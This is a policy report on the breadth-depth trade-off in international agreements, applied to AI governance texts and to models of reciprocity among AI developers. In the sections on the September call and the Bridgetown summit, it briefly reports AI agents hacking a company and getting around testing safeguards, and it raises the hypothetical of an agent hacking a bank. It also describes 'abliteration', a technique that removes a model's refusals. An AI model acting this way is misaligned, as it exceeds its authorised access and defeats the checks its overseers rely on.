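Downs and colleagues also gave another reason to start with a small group. In their 1998 model, the members of an organisation vote on one policy that all of them must follow. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, illustrates the model with eleven states, ordered from the one that wants the least pollution to the one that wants the most. If all eleven belong and a simple majority decides, they will adopt the policy the sixth state prefers. If only the first five belong, they will adopt the much stricter policy the third state prefers.

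Gilligan traces this result to the assumption that every member must follow the same policy. Two states that care about a lake can agree to keep it very clean. If a third state wants to go on polluting, the first two gain nothing by polluting more, because the third would still prefer its neighbours' factories to be clean. It therefore makes sense for the treaty to set strict limits for the first two and a looser one for the third.

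To show this, Gilligan models a negotiation in which one state proposes a limit for each member. In his numerical example there are five states. Without a treaty, four of them would each pollute by 1 unit and the fifth, reluctant state would pollute by 2:

| | Proposer | Each of the three other willing states | Reluctant state | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Treaty without the reluctant state | 0.47 | 0.33 | 2 | 3.47 |
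| Treaty of all five | 0.51 | 0.11 | 1.34 | 2.18 |

When the reluctant state joins, three of the others cut their pollution more deeply. The reluctant state's pollution does the most harm, so they accept stricter limits in exchange for that state's cuts. The proposer takes some of the gain for itself and pollutes slightly more than under the narrower treaty, but total pollution is much lower.

Several well-known agreements fit this pattern. The Montreal Protocol allowed countries different levels of use of chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It began with 29 states and the European Community, which together accounted for 82% of the world's consumption of the main chemicals. The founders of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade invited protectionist countries as well as free traders. By contrast, members of a monetary union must share one money supply, and European governments argued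 about whether a core group should go ahead first.

Uniform duties are common, however. Finus lists three European air pollution protocols that set the same target for every member, such as a 30% cut in sulphur emissions. Uniform duties may be easier to negotiate because members don't have to argue about who deserves a lower target.

A more serious limit to Gilligan's result is that a treaty in his model takes effect only if every invited state accepts it. The reluctant state would be better off outside, benefiting from the others' cuts while making none of its own. It signs because refusing would leave everyone without a treaty and force another round of bargaining. Gilligan acknowledges this limitation. The assumption removes the temptation to stay outside that keeps Barrett's agreements small, so the two models do not contradict each other.

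### Evidence from 211 environmental treaties

Few researchers have tested the trade-off on a large number of agreements. *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?* (Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, 2013) tests it on 211 environmental treaties and protocols that were open to every country. It counts the countries that had ratified each one by 2006, from 1 to 180, and adjusts for older treaties having had longer to attract members.

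They argue that depth has several parts that may affect membership differently. They therefore read each treaty and recorded separately whether it contained specific numerical targets, monitoring, enforcement, a procedure for settling disputes, help for members, and a secretariat. They then used a negative binomial regression, a method for counts that vary widely, to estimate how each feature was related to the number of ratifications, holding the other features and the treaty's subject constant.

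| Feature of the treaty | Difference in ratifications | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Specific targets | −30% | Yes |
| Monitoring | +6% | No |
| Enforcement | +6% | No |
| Dispute settlement | +29% | Yes |
| Help for all members | +79% | Yes |
| Help for developing countries | +648% | Yes |
| Its own secretariat | −34% | Yes |

Bernauer and colleagues conclude that governments do not have to weaken a treaty to attract members. Specific targets do seem to deter countries from joining, but assistance and dispute settlement can offset this effect.

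The estimates for monitoring and enforcement offer limited reassurance because their margins of error range from a fall of about 22% to a rise of more than 40%. The researchers also note that many of these provisions may have little force in practice. A country has no reason to avoid an inspection system if it expects no inspections. The study recorded only whether a provision existed, so it can't show how countries would respond to a strong one.

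The figure for specific targets is also uncertain. In an earlier version of the study, the effect was negative but not statistically significant. The researchers suspect that the true effect is larger than their estimate, because negotiators who want many members may weaken a treaty before any country can ratify it. The hardest problems may never produce a treaty at all. The effect of help for developing countries may instead be overestimated. Negotiators tend to offer help in treaties that they want every country to join, so some of the very large difference may come from the kind of treaty and not from the help. But the association is strongest among the poorest countries, as one would expect if the help itself attracted them.

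The number of ratifications also doesn't show what each country promised. Bernauer and colleagues classify the Kyoto Protocol as a treaty with specific targets, and 109 countries in their data had ratified it. But if only 37 countries took on cuts, about two-thirds of those that ratified had no target to meet. Kyoto is therefore better evidence for Gilligan's argument that unequal duties can attract many members than for the idea that countries readily accept demanding duties.

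### Agreements that grow over time

In the models so far, parties decide once. In *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements Under Partial Cooperation* (Colombo, Labrecciosa and Van Long, 2022), countries can join or leave at any moment while they build up a lasting public good. The agreement specifies how much weight, between 0 and 1, each member gives to the other members' benefits. This weight is high in a "tight" agreement and low in a "loose" one.

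In their main numerical example, there are 120 countries and the benefits end after ten periods. Their formulas give these results for a weight of 0.8 and a weight of 0.2:

| | Tight agreement (0.8) | Loose agreement (0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Members at the start | 3 | 6 |
| Members after five periods | 4 | 12 |
| Members after nine periods | 16 | 60 |
| Contributions stop after | 9.87 periods | 9.50 periods |

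Membership rises because a contribution has less time to produce benefits as the end approaches, so it is worth making only if more members share them. Eventually even a group of all 120 would not find it worthwhile, and the agreement ends. The loose agreement ends sooner because its members give less weight to one another's benefits.

Colombo and colleagues therefore describe loose agreements as broad, shallow and short-lived, but they prove that the world is better off under a loose agreement than under a tight one for as long as the loose agreement lasts. Welfare after it ends depends on the parameter values, but in this example the loose agreement lasts only about 4% less time than the tight one. If the benefits continue forever, the agreement does too, and a low enough weight can bring in every country and produce the best possible outcome.

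This result is more favourable to loose agreements than Finus's because of how countries contribute in the model. Costs and benefits rise in a straight line up to a fixed limit, so a member contributes either as much as it can or nothing. Members contribute just as much under the loose agreement as under the tight one, and the agreements differ only in that the loose one needs more members before contributing becomes worthwhile. At each moment it has just enough members, so each has a strong reason to stay, because the others would stop contributing if it left. Where members can make half an effort, as AI developers surely can, looser terms could reduce contributions more than this model allows.

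Colombo and colleagues point out that membership of six environmental agreements grew, as their model predicts. This is weak support, because parliaments take different amounts of time to ratify any treaty, so membership would grow even if the model were wrong.

### What divides the results

Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about what happens when a party refuses to join. In the coalition model, the others carry on with slightly less effort, so refusing is attractive. In Gilligan's negotiation, nothing happens until everyone accepts, and in the dynamic model, one departure stops all contributions. Large memberships are much easier to sustain in the last two cases.

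An AI agreement could resemble either. If the United States or China refused to limit its own developers, the other would probably refuse as well, so neither could expect to free ride on the other's limits. But if a smaller state or a company outside the leading group refused, the others would go ahead without it, so it faces much the same choice as an outsider in Barrett's model.

Whether wider membership weakens commitments also depends on whether the parties can accept different duties. An agreement could require thorough testing from the few developers of the most capable models and ask other companies only to report serious incidents. Adding a reluctant company to the group that only reports incidents would not weaken the testing requirements. But if the agreement set one testing standard for everyone, the parties might have to lower it until the least willing company they needed would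 sign.

The studies also measure depth differently. Finus, Harstad, and Colombo and colleagues treat it as the weight members give to their joint benefit, and lowering that weight doesn't necessarily reduce what each member does. Gilligan looks at the limits that members accept, while Bernauer and colleagues look at what the treaty text contains. A treaty could have targets, monitoring and enforcement and still require nothing that its members weren't already doing. None of these studies measures how much real agreements changed their members' behaviour, which a direct test of the trade-off would require.

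## What AI agreements so far ask of their members

AI agreements are too recent for a test of that kind. But their texts and membership lists are mostly public, so one can at least compare what the parties were willing to sign. The table covers eight arrangements made between November 2023 and November 2026. Several remain open for signature, so some counts are correct only as of a particular date.

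| Agreement | States | Companies | Notable absentees | Duties | Monitoring and penalties | Help to members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 and the EU | None | Russia | General concern about frontier risks | None | General aim only |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | None | 16, later 20 | DeepSeek | Specific, but each company sets its own risk limits | Companies publish their own plans; no penalties | None |
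| Council of Europe convention, September 2024 | 9 and the EU on the first day | None | China | Binding but general, mainly for public authorities | Members report to a joint conference; no penalties | None specific |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58 on the day | None | United States, United Kingdom | General principles | None | General aim only |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | More than 90 | None | None of the leading AI states | Voluntary and general | None | Voluntary projects to widen access to AI |
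| World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | 29 | None | United States | Stated aims only | None announced | None announced |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | 20 and the European Commission | None | United States, China, France, United Kingdom | Fairly specific, but worded as requests | None | Asks for access to expertise in all regions |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | 9 on 10 November; 18 leaders by 23 November | 9 or 10; 11 AI leaders by 23 November | United States, China, Google, Meta | Some specific promises, many qualified | National oversight and some outside evaluation; no penalties | Shared public store of evaluations |

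### The summit declarations

Half of these texts came out of a series of AI summits. The first two, at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023 and in Seoul in May 2024, focused on safety, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. At Bletchley Park, the United States and China agreed that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, but the governments there promised little more than to keep studying the risks together.

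The companies that signed in Seoul, including Google, Meta and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, made more specific promises. Each agreed to publish a plan stating how much risk from a model it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. However, a company could easily keep its promise by choosing a lax limit, and some companies missed the deadline for publishing a plan.

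At the third summit, in Paris in February 2025, the hosts shifted the emphasis from safety to AI adoption. RUSI judged in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that discussions of risk were "not so much deprioritised as excised", and participants presented companies' safety frameworks in hotels around the city. The final statement, as ThePrint quotes it, favours AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". China and India signed it, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not, The Brussels Times reported in *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025).

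Principles this general would have been very easy for either government to keep, so free riding does not explain why they stayed out. According to eWeek, a British government spokesperson instead mentioned national security and "global governance". A minister denied that Britain was siding with the United States. The American refusal may have had more to do with ideology. The University of Oxford's expert comment *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance* notes that Vice President Vance had warned against foreign rules that "tighten screws" on American technology companies. It suggests that, from that point of view, an appeal to inclusiveness and international frameworks could itself look biased.

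A year later, the United States signed the New Delhi declaration, along with China and most of the countries that had been in Paris. In *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) report more than 90 signatories. They welcome the declaration's attention to poorer countries' access to AI, but object that its commitments are voluntary and that governments set up no way to track them. The summits have no secretariat and the host changes each time, so nobody is responsible for checking what became of the previous year's promises.

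The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French think tank that works on major AI risks, was blunter about the declaration, titling its commentary *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("seven chakras and zero constraints for AI"). The chakras are the declaration's seven parts, one of which covers democratising AI resources.

### Two treaties

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024, and the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union signed on the first day. Members must ensure that public authorities use AI in ways that respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For private companies, each government can either apply the treaty's duties or take other measures. Governments need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security. Like the Moscow Treaty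 on nuclear weapons, the convention is binding but not necessarily deep, since a government could probably join without requiring anything new of a frontier developer.

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai in July 2026. The signatories include Russia, Brazil, ten African countries and twelve Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). The organisation's official aims are to promote cooperation and make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). These aims are too general to show whether it will ever ask its members to restrain a developer.

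The organisation's membership overlaps with that of Western-led initiatives, so it is not simply a Chinese bloc facing a Western one. Kazakhstan signed the Shanghai agreement in July and, two months later, a call led by Finland and Norway for stricter control of frontier models.

### The September call

Finland and Norway launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September 2026, as the United Nations General Assembly was opening. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. The signatories cite recent cases in which AI systems got around testing safeguards and entered real systems without permission.

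AI agreements so far call on companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. The boldest request is that UN members explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

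The official list of signatories in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) covers 20 states and the European Commission. It has 22 names because Finland's president and prime minister are both on it, along with the Commission's president. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) gives the number of signatories as 22 countries. France was not among the signatories, as *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* (Le Monde Informatique) pointed out.

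This text's ideas about verification are as ambitious as any in the table, but its signatories mostly ask others to act. The companies that would have to submit to mandatory testing did not sign, nor did the two governments with the most power over them. The day after the launch, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules on AI. He welcomed the leaders' appeals but wanted every country to license AI companies, hold them liable for harm and halt work on the most dangerous capabilities. He also wanted countries to bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from their markets. A user state can bar a company without waiting for the United States or China to act, though it would lose access to that company's models.

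### The Paris Call's three commitments

On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting of about 50 leaders, executives and researchers. It produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, the only text in the table that both governments and developers signed. The full text is in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

The signatories made three commitments, but the verbs vary a good deal within each. In some places they "commit" or "agree" to do something, and in others they only "recognize" or "acknowledge" that it matters:

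| Commitment | What signatories commit or agree to do | What they only recognise or acknowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Common evaluation and risk management | Establish a common framework; publish non-sensitive results in a standard format; create a shared public repository | Existing networks of evaluators can make results easier to compare |
| Responsibility and accountability | Comply with national safety standards. Developers also commit to disclose capabilities and known risks, support some outside evaluation, build shutdown mechanisms and work on clear governance | Governments: laws should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage. Developers: people can remove safeguards from models; internal governance must include continuous risk management and protect internal researchers |
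| Information sharing and early warning | Share information and report, in general terms. Governments also commit to offer whistleblowers confidential channels | It would be valuable to classify incidents in the same way, share timely warnings and explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help |

The first commitment covers dangerous misuse, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, as well as loss of control. If developers publish results in the same format, outsiders and rivals can compare their models more easily. The signatories set no date for the framework or the repository and did not say who decides which results are too sensitive to publish.

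The second begins with the firmest language in the text. Signatories commit to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards", meaning the standards that national authorities have set or recognised. This could therefore require a lot of work from a company operating in a country with demanding standards, but it requires nothing in a country that has none.

Developers promise to disclose what their models can do, but don't specify to whom or how soon. Their promise on shutdown mechanisms is clearer, and it extends to training and internal use, so it covers unreleased models. It applies only to operations within the developer's control, which leaves out open-weight models that others have already downloaded. It also requires developers to be able to stop a model, but doesn't specify when they must stop it.

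The promise to support outside evaluation has the most qualifications. It applies "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the support must be "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already admits outside evaluators could keep this promise without changing anything, and one that admits none could cite its existing practices as a reason not to start.

Developers acknowledge the risk from techniques that remove a model's safeguards, such as "abliteration", which alters a model so that it stops refusing harmful requests. They want to address this risk while preserving the benefits of open weights, but they do not promise any particular action. A firm duty would have been especially useful because misuse of such models is mostly a weakest-link problem. It would also have been awkward for several signatories that publish or host open-weight models,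 including Mistral AI and Hugging Face.

The third commitment is weaker in its details than in its opening. The signatories are "committed" to early warning systems and call rapid alerts essential, but they recognise only the "value" of sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents and failures of control. The whistleblower channels are the clearest promise, and they could matter more than they seem to. Employees often know about a problem before anyone outside the company does, so these channels could provide modest monitoring that does not rely on the company's own account.

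Several of the Paris Call's points are weaker than their counterparts in the September call. The September signatories wanted mandatory testing before release and an institution that could enable verification. The Paris Call instead includes outside evaluation where appropriate and the question of whether a cooperation mechanism would help. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed both texts, and may have accepted weaker terms to get the companies' signatures, as a trade-off between breadth and depth would predict. But the weaker terms could also reflect the texts' different hosts, or the fact that promising to do something is harder than asking others to do it.

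The official copies of the Paris Call differ by one word, "verification". The preamble of the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists it among the matters on which the signatories want immediate results, as does the Dutch copy. The same sentence in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) omits it. The discrepancy is unfortunate because the text offers least on verification, though no commitment depends on that sentence.

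### Who signed the Paris Call

The official lists differ too, partly because the Call remains open. The Canadian list, dated 9 November, has six states, ten companies and four civil society groups. The Dutch list, dated 10 November, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but omits the Japanese company Sakana AI and all the civil society groups. On 23 November Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. The 18 may represent fewer states, since a president and a prime minister of the same country could both have signed, as Finland's did in September.

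Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft are the best-known companies on both lists. Some of the others, such as the AI video company Synthesia, are not frontier developers, so the number of companies overstates how much of the frontier the Call covers. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting (Stanciuc 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Neither list includes a Chinese company.

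Google and Meta had both signed in Seoul, so they cannot object to all voluntary commitments. Their absence matters more than the absence of most states. If Google's models are as capable as those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which did sign, an accident at Google would be as dangerous as one at either company, and both would still have a rival that had made none of these promises.

### Criticism and defence of the Call

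CeSIA complained that the Call lacks force, and Stanciuc's report specifically notes that it sets no shared risk limits. Developers might, for example, agree not to release any model that gives a novice effective help with a biological weapon, as measured by an agreed test. Without such a limit, two companies could run the same test on equally dangerous models and publish the same result. One could release its model while the other held back, and both could be complying with the Call.

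In September, the *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), from CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect, had urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. The Paris Call is much less strict. It mentions growing autonomy and loss of control as risks but sets no limit on such work. AI Safety Connect is still among the civil society groups on the Canadian list, so a group can find the Call inadequate and still think it worth supporting.

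Macron justified the Call by saying that AI poses "real risks to our collective security" and that the participants had agreed on priorities for dealing with them, including public and independent evaluation of the most advanced models and faster sharing of alerts. Developers had been asking for some of this. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told G7 leaders in June that the world needed an international forum to set accepted testing standards. In September, Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Hugging Face's Clément Delangue made a similar appeal to the UN Security Council.

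There is a good argument for starting with tests. Companies that measure danger differently cannot agree on a meaningful limit, because each could choose the test on which its own model looks safest. Common methods would prevent this. But the signatories have not promised to move on to shared limits once they have the tests, so the argument supports the Call only as a first step, and someone would still have to propose those limits.

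### Bridgetown and a framework within a year

Two weeks after the Paris meeting, on 23 November, the United Nations and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. There, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to start discussing a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), the framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models. Countries would also get support to put these measures into practice.

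Guterres wanted states to develop the framework within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to keep pressing for it for most of that time. His call is a request, not a mandate for negotiations, so no state has to take part. The United States had rejected any international scheme two months earlier.

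The summit brought in countries that have had little say so far. Guterres noted that 111 of the countries at the UN's dialogue on AI in July had never taken part in a discussion of AI. Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados argued that a buyer should be able to cut off its access to a model in an emergency, and that this has "to be a condition of the sale". She also agreed that a frontier laboratory should have to pay if one of its AI agents hacked a Barbadian bank. These demands are more practical than most in the declarations, and a small country could write them into its contracts if the supplier would still sell to it.

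Participants also issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which urges governments, companies, banks and foundations to invest more in poorer countries' ability to build and test AI. The participants proposed regional pools of processors to give every country a basic level of computing power. Bernauer and colleagues found that environmental treaties offering help to developing countries had far more ratifications. A similar offer could therefore bring many user states into a UN framework, but it would give the United States and China much less reason to join.

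In a video message to the summit, Macron argued that companies should have to agree to the principles of the Paris Call before they get access to markets. This could give Google and Meta a commercial reason to sign, at least if the countries applying the condition were large enough markets. It would also make it more important to define what agreement requires, since a company could otherwise gain access just by signing.

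### Is there a trade-off between breadth and depth?

The agreements in the table with more member states seem to ask less of them. More than 90 states signed a voluntary declaration in New Delhi, and 58 accepted general principles in Paris. The Paris Call has more specific promises but far fewer states. No text in the table signed by both the United States and China contains a specific duty for frontier developers.

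The Seoul commitments are an exception to this pattern. They had the most specific promise about when to stop and the widest membership among developers, including Google, Meta and Zhipu, which are not in the Paris Call. One explanation is that each company could set its own limit, much as countries write their own pledges under the Paris Agreement on climate change. If so, the companies may have kept the group large by making the promise easy for each of them, and the promise may be shallower than its wording suggests.

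The table also doesn't separate several possible reasons why countries sign. The New Delhi declaration requires little of its members, but it also focuses on wider access to AI, which most countries want, and either feature could have attracted signatures. The February 2025 statement was about as undemanding, yet two important states did not sign it. A new American administration had taken office a few weeks earlier, and a change of government can alter a country's willingness to sign even when the terms stay the same.

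Eight texts are too few to distinguish between these explanations. The texts also aren't independent, since many of the same governments signed several of them and the Paris Call openly builds on the Seoul commitments and the September call. The table also leaves out drafts that nobody would sign.

A few cases are enough to disprove some sweeping claims about cooperation on AI. The United States and China have signed at least two of the same texts on AI, so their rivalry does not prevent every joint statement. Competing developers have also accepted the same written promises.

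The Paris Call offers a slightly better comparison because its text stayed almost the same while its membership grew from six states to as many as 18. The later signatories evidently did not need weaker terms. But a state without a frontier developer has little to change under the Call, so its signature is a poor test of whether the terms deter anyone. A signature from Google or the United States would be a much better test. If either asked for changes before signing, comparing the old and new wording would show what had been conceded to secure its membership.

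## How reciprocity works when the parties are many

None of the eight AI agreements penalises a member that breaks its promises. A member may still keep them if it expects the others to stop keeping theirs once it cheats. Making one's own cooperation depend on what others have done is called reciprocity. It works easily enough between two neighbours who see each other every day, and in a simple model, having many more parties does little harm in itself. The problems are mistakes, which multiply in a large group, and punishments that arrive too late or that nobody expects the others to carry out.

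### The repeated game

Suppose *n* developers each choose every month whether to contribute to something that helps them all, such as shared safety research. A contribution costs the developer *c* and gives every developer, including itself, a benefit of *b*. If *b* is smaller than *c* but *nb* is larger, each month is a prisoner's dilemma. When all contribute, each gets *nb* − *c*. A developer that stops while the others continue gets *c* − *b* more.

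Now suppose they agree that everyone will stop for good if anyone defects, and that they notice a defection *L* months after it begins. A cheat gains *c* − *b* in each of those months and then loses *nb* − *c* in every later one. How it weighs the two depends on *d*, the weight it gives to next month compared with this one. If *d* is 0.9, a benefit next month counts for 90% as much as the same benefit today. The gains from cheating are then worth (*c* − *b*)(1 − *d*^*L*)/(1 − *d*), and the losses are worth (*nb* − *c*)*d*^*L*/(1 − *d*). Cheating doesn't pay if the losses are at least as large as the gains, which simplifies to

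*d*^*L* ≥ (*c* − *b*)/((*n* − 1)*b*).

With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 0.3, the condition becomes easier to meet as the group grows:

| Developers | Lowest *d*^*L* that sustains cooperation | Longest delay they can afford if *d* is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.778 | 2 months |
| 10 | 0.259 | 12 months |
| 20 | 0.123 | 19 months |

A developer that cheats in a group of twenty risks losing nineteen other contributions, compared with only three in a group of four. This comparison slightly overstates the advantage of large groups, because it assumes that a contribution is worth the same to each developer whatever the group's size. If each contribution is worth 6 in total, split equally among the developers, the threshold rises with group size, but only from 0.123 for twenty developers to 0.158 for a hundred, and it never exceeds 0.167.

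A response from part of the group can be enough. If *m* of the others stop, the condition is that *d*^*L* × *mb* must be at least *c* − *b*. With *d* at 0.9 and a defection noticed after one month, three of the nineteen are enough.

The weight *d* that a developer gives to next month depends on its patience, but it also falls if the developer thinks the race may be over soon or that it may go bankrupt. If *d* falls to 0.5, twenty developers can tolerate a delay of only three months. If everyone knew which month would be the last, nobody would have a reason to contribute in it. They would then have nothing to lose by defecting in the month before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month.

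### False alarms

The model so far assumes that nobody is wrongly accused. Suppose instead that each honest developer has a 2% chance per month of appearing to cheat, for example because an evaluator misreads a test or a permitted training run resembles a forbidden one. The chance of at least one false alarm in a month is 5.9% with three developers and 33.2% with twenty. If everyone stops cooperating for good at the first alarm, cooperation among honest developers will last about 17 months on average with three developers and about three months with twenty.

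With *d* at 0.9 and counting all future months, cooperation is worth 50 to each of the twenty developers if it is never interrupted, but only 12.5 with false alarms. Contributing is still each developer's best choice, so every member would keep the agreement and false alarms would still make it collapse.

Economists know this problem from price-fixing cartels. In *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984), Green and Porter considered firms that can see the market price but not one another's output. A low price may mean that a member has secretly produced too much, or just that demand is weak. Either way, the firms have to respond with a period of heavy competition, because otherwise members could cheat safely. Porter had already found this pattern of price wars and recoveries in an American railway cartel of the 1880s. A safety agreement can fail in the same way.

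### When punishment comes too late

A threat to stop cooperating deters only a party that will still need the others' cooperation later. A developer that cheats for long enough may get so far ahead that it no longer needs their cooperation.

Suppose that twenty developers, with *d* at 0.9, take six months to notice a defection. An honest developer can expect 50 in total and a cheat only 26.7. If those six months also give the cheat some chance of a permanent lead, worth another 100 to it today, cheating is the better choice when that chance is above about 23%. If the others take twelve months to notice, a 9% chance is enough. Harsher punishment wouldn't help, because the others are already threatening to stop cooperating for good. They would have to notice sooner, or make it harder to turn a few months of cheating into a lasting advantage.

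Reciprocity suits some AI promises better than others. If a company fails to report an incident, its rivals can respond a month later without having lost much. But if it secretly uses its best model to build a much stronger successor, its rivals may have nothing left to bargain with.

### Threats that hurt those who make them

Even a threat of prompt punishment may not be believable. As in the coalition model, if everyone stops cooperating to punish a cheater, the members who carry out the punishment are hurt too. The threat won't deter a member that expects the others to agree to start again instead of punishing it.

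A punishment is more believable if those who carry it out do at least as well as they would by forgiving the offender at once. For example, if the offender makes amends by contributing alone for a month, each of the others gets 0.3. In a group of four, ordinary cooperation gives each member only 0.2, so the others prefer to punish. In a group of five, it gives each member 0.5, so they would rather forgive. If cooperation requires every member to contribute in full, such amends can sustain it in a group of at most four.

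This leaves a choice between a narrow but deep treaty, in which a small group does a lot, and a broad but shallow one, in which a large group does less. In *Consensus Treaties* (2002), Barrett somewhat weakens the usual standard of rationality and finds that countries will then often do better with a broad but shallow "consensus treaty", in which they choose the level of effort that is best for them all, provided that every country takes part.

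The twenty developers show why the broad treaty might win, though the figures are not Barrett's. Suppose each contributes a quarter of the full amount. A developer that defects must then contribute the full amount for one month, while the others cut back from 25% to 20.5%. The others get 1.26 that month instead of the usual 1.25, so they gain nothing by calling off the punishment. The offender gets 0.47 instead of 1.25, losing more than it gained by defecting. It also does slightly better by making amends at once than by delaying.

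| | Members | Contribution per member | Total | Member's payoff | Outsider's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow and deep | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Broad and shallow | 20 | 0.25 | 5 | 1.25 | – |
| Everyone in full (threat not believable) | 20 | 1 | 20 | 5 | – |

The shallow agreement is easier to enforce because a member that normally gives a quarter can be made to give more for a month as amends, whereas one that already gives everything cannot. In this example, a developer does better under the broad agreement than by free riding on the narrow one. But this result depends on there being many parties. With twelve developers, such amends would support contributions of at most about 31%, for a total of 3.7, which is less than the narrow agreement of four would achieve.

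### Milder and better-aimed responses

Developers can limit the harm from false alarms by responding less drastically. The next table compares several responses for twenty developers, with *d* at 0.9 and the same 2% error rate. A real defection always raises an alarm, and the other developers respond the following month. Each response is strong enough to make cheating unprofitable.

| Response to an alarm | Value of the agreement to an honest developer |
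|---|---|
| Everyone stops for good | 12.5 |
| Everyone stops for one month | 38.5 |
| Three others stop for one month | About 47 |
| Only the accused pays, at a cost of 1 | 49.8 |
| (No false alarms at all) | 50 |

Forgiveness alone recovers most of the loss. A cheat loses much more from a month's suspension than the 0.7 it gained, so a longer suspension would only increase the losses from mistakes. But if the others took six months to notice, a cheat would gain 3.3 and lose only 2.7 from a month's suspension, so they would need to suspend it for a second month.

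Penalizing only the accused developer works better still, because the other nineteen keep contributing. But they have to know who cheated, and they need something they can withhold from that developer alone. They could withhold early warnings about dangerous failures, although this could put the public at risk. Published research won't work, since anyone can read it.

Members can also check an alarm with a second test before they act on it. If the second test is wrong as rarely as the first, and for unrelated reasons, the chance that someone in the group acts on a false alarm falls from 33.2% to 0.8% a month. Two tests that share a flaw would offer much less protection. The check also takes time, which a group that can tolerate a delay of 19 months has but a group worried about a permanent lead does not.

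### Shared records and the law merchant

Penalties aimed at a particular cheater are harder to organise when the parties rarely deal with one another directly. In *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992), Kandori studied a community whose members keep meeting new partners. One way to deter cheating there is for anyone who has been cheated to start cheating too. Members then avoid cheating first because they fear that distrust will spread from person to person, but a single mistake can start the same spread and ruin cooperation for everybody.

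Kandori's alternative is to give each member a label that new partners can see, like a licence or a membership card. Partners punish a member with a bad label for a fixed time, and then the label is cleared. If members care enough about the future, this can sustain cooperation in a community of any size, even when they know nothing about a partner except the label. The rule for changing labels must distinguish between cheating an honest partner and punishing a guilty one. Otherwise, a company that stopped sharing warnings with a rival that had hidden an accident would get a bad label itself, and few companies would want to punish a rival.

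Someone has to keep the labels up to date. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) models the private judges who settled disputes between merchants at medieval fairs under a body of commercial custom called the law merchant. In the model, a judge can't seize goods or imprison anyone. Before a deal, a trader pays the judge a small fee to learn whether the other trader has ignored an earlier judgment. If the deal goes wrong, a trader who paid the fee can bring a case, and the judge can award damages. If the other trader refuses to pay the damages, the judge records this, and others then refuse to deal honestly with that trader.

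Suppose an honest deal is worth 1 to each side, while a cheat makes 2 and the victim loses 1. The fee is 0.1 and *d* is again 0.9. If the judge orders a cheat to pay damages of 2, refusing would mean losing future trade worth 8.1, so the cheat does better to pay. That leaves the cheat with nothing from a deal that would have brought 1 if done honestly, so traders who expect this don't cheat.

Every trader benefits if others check records and refuse to deal with cheats, but each would rather not pay the fee for checking. Allowing only traders who checked beforehand to bring a case gives each a private reason to check. The judge also needs a reason to be honest, since a judge who controls reputations could demand bribes for keeping them clean. Milgrom and colleagues show that the prospect of future fees can be enough to prevent this.

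The historical example is less convincing than the model. Edwards and Ogilvie, in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?* (2012), argue that the fairs relied heavily on public courts and officials who could compel merchants to obey. Information may therefore have helped most where some authority could enforce the rules.

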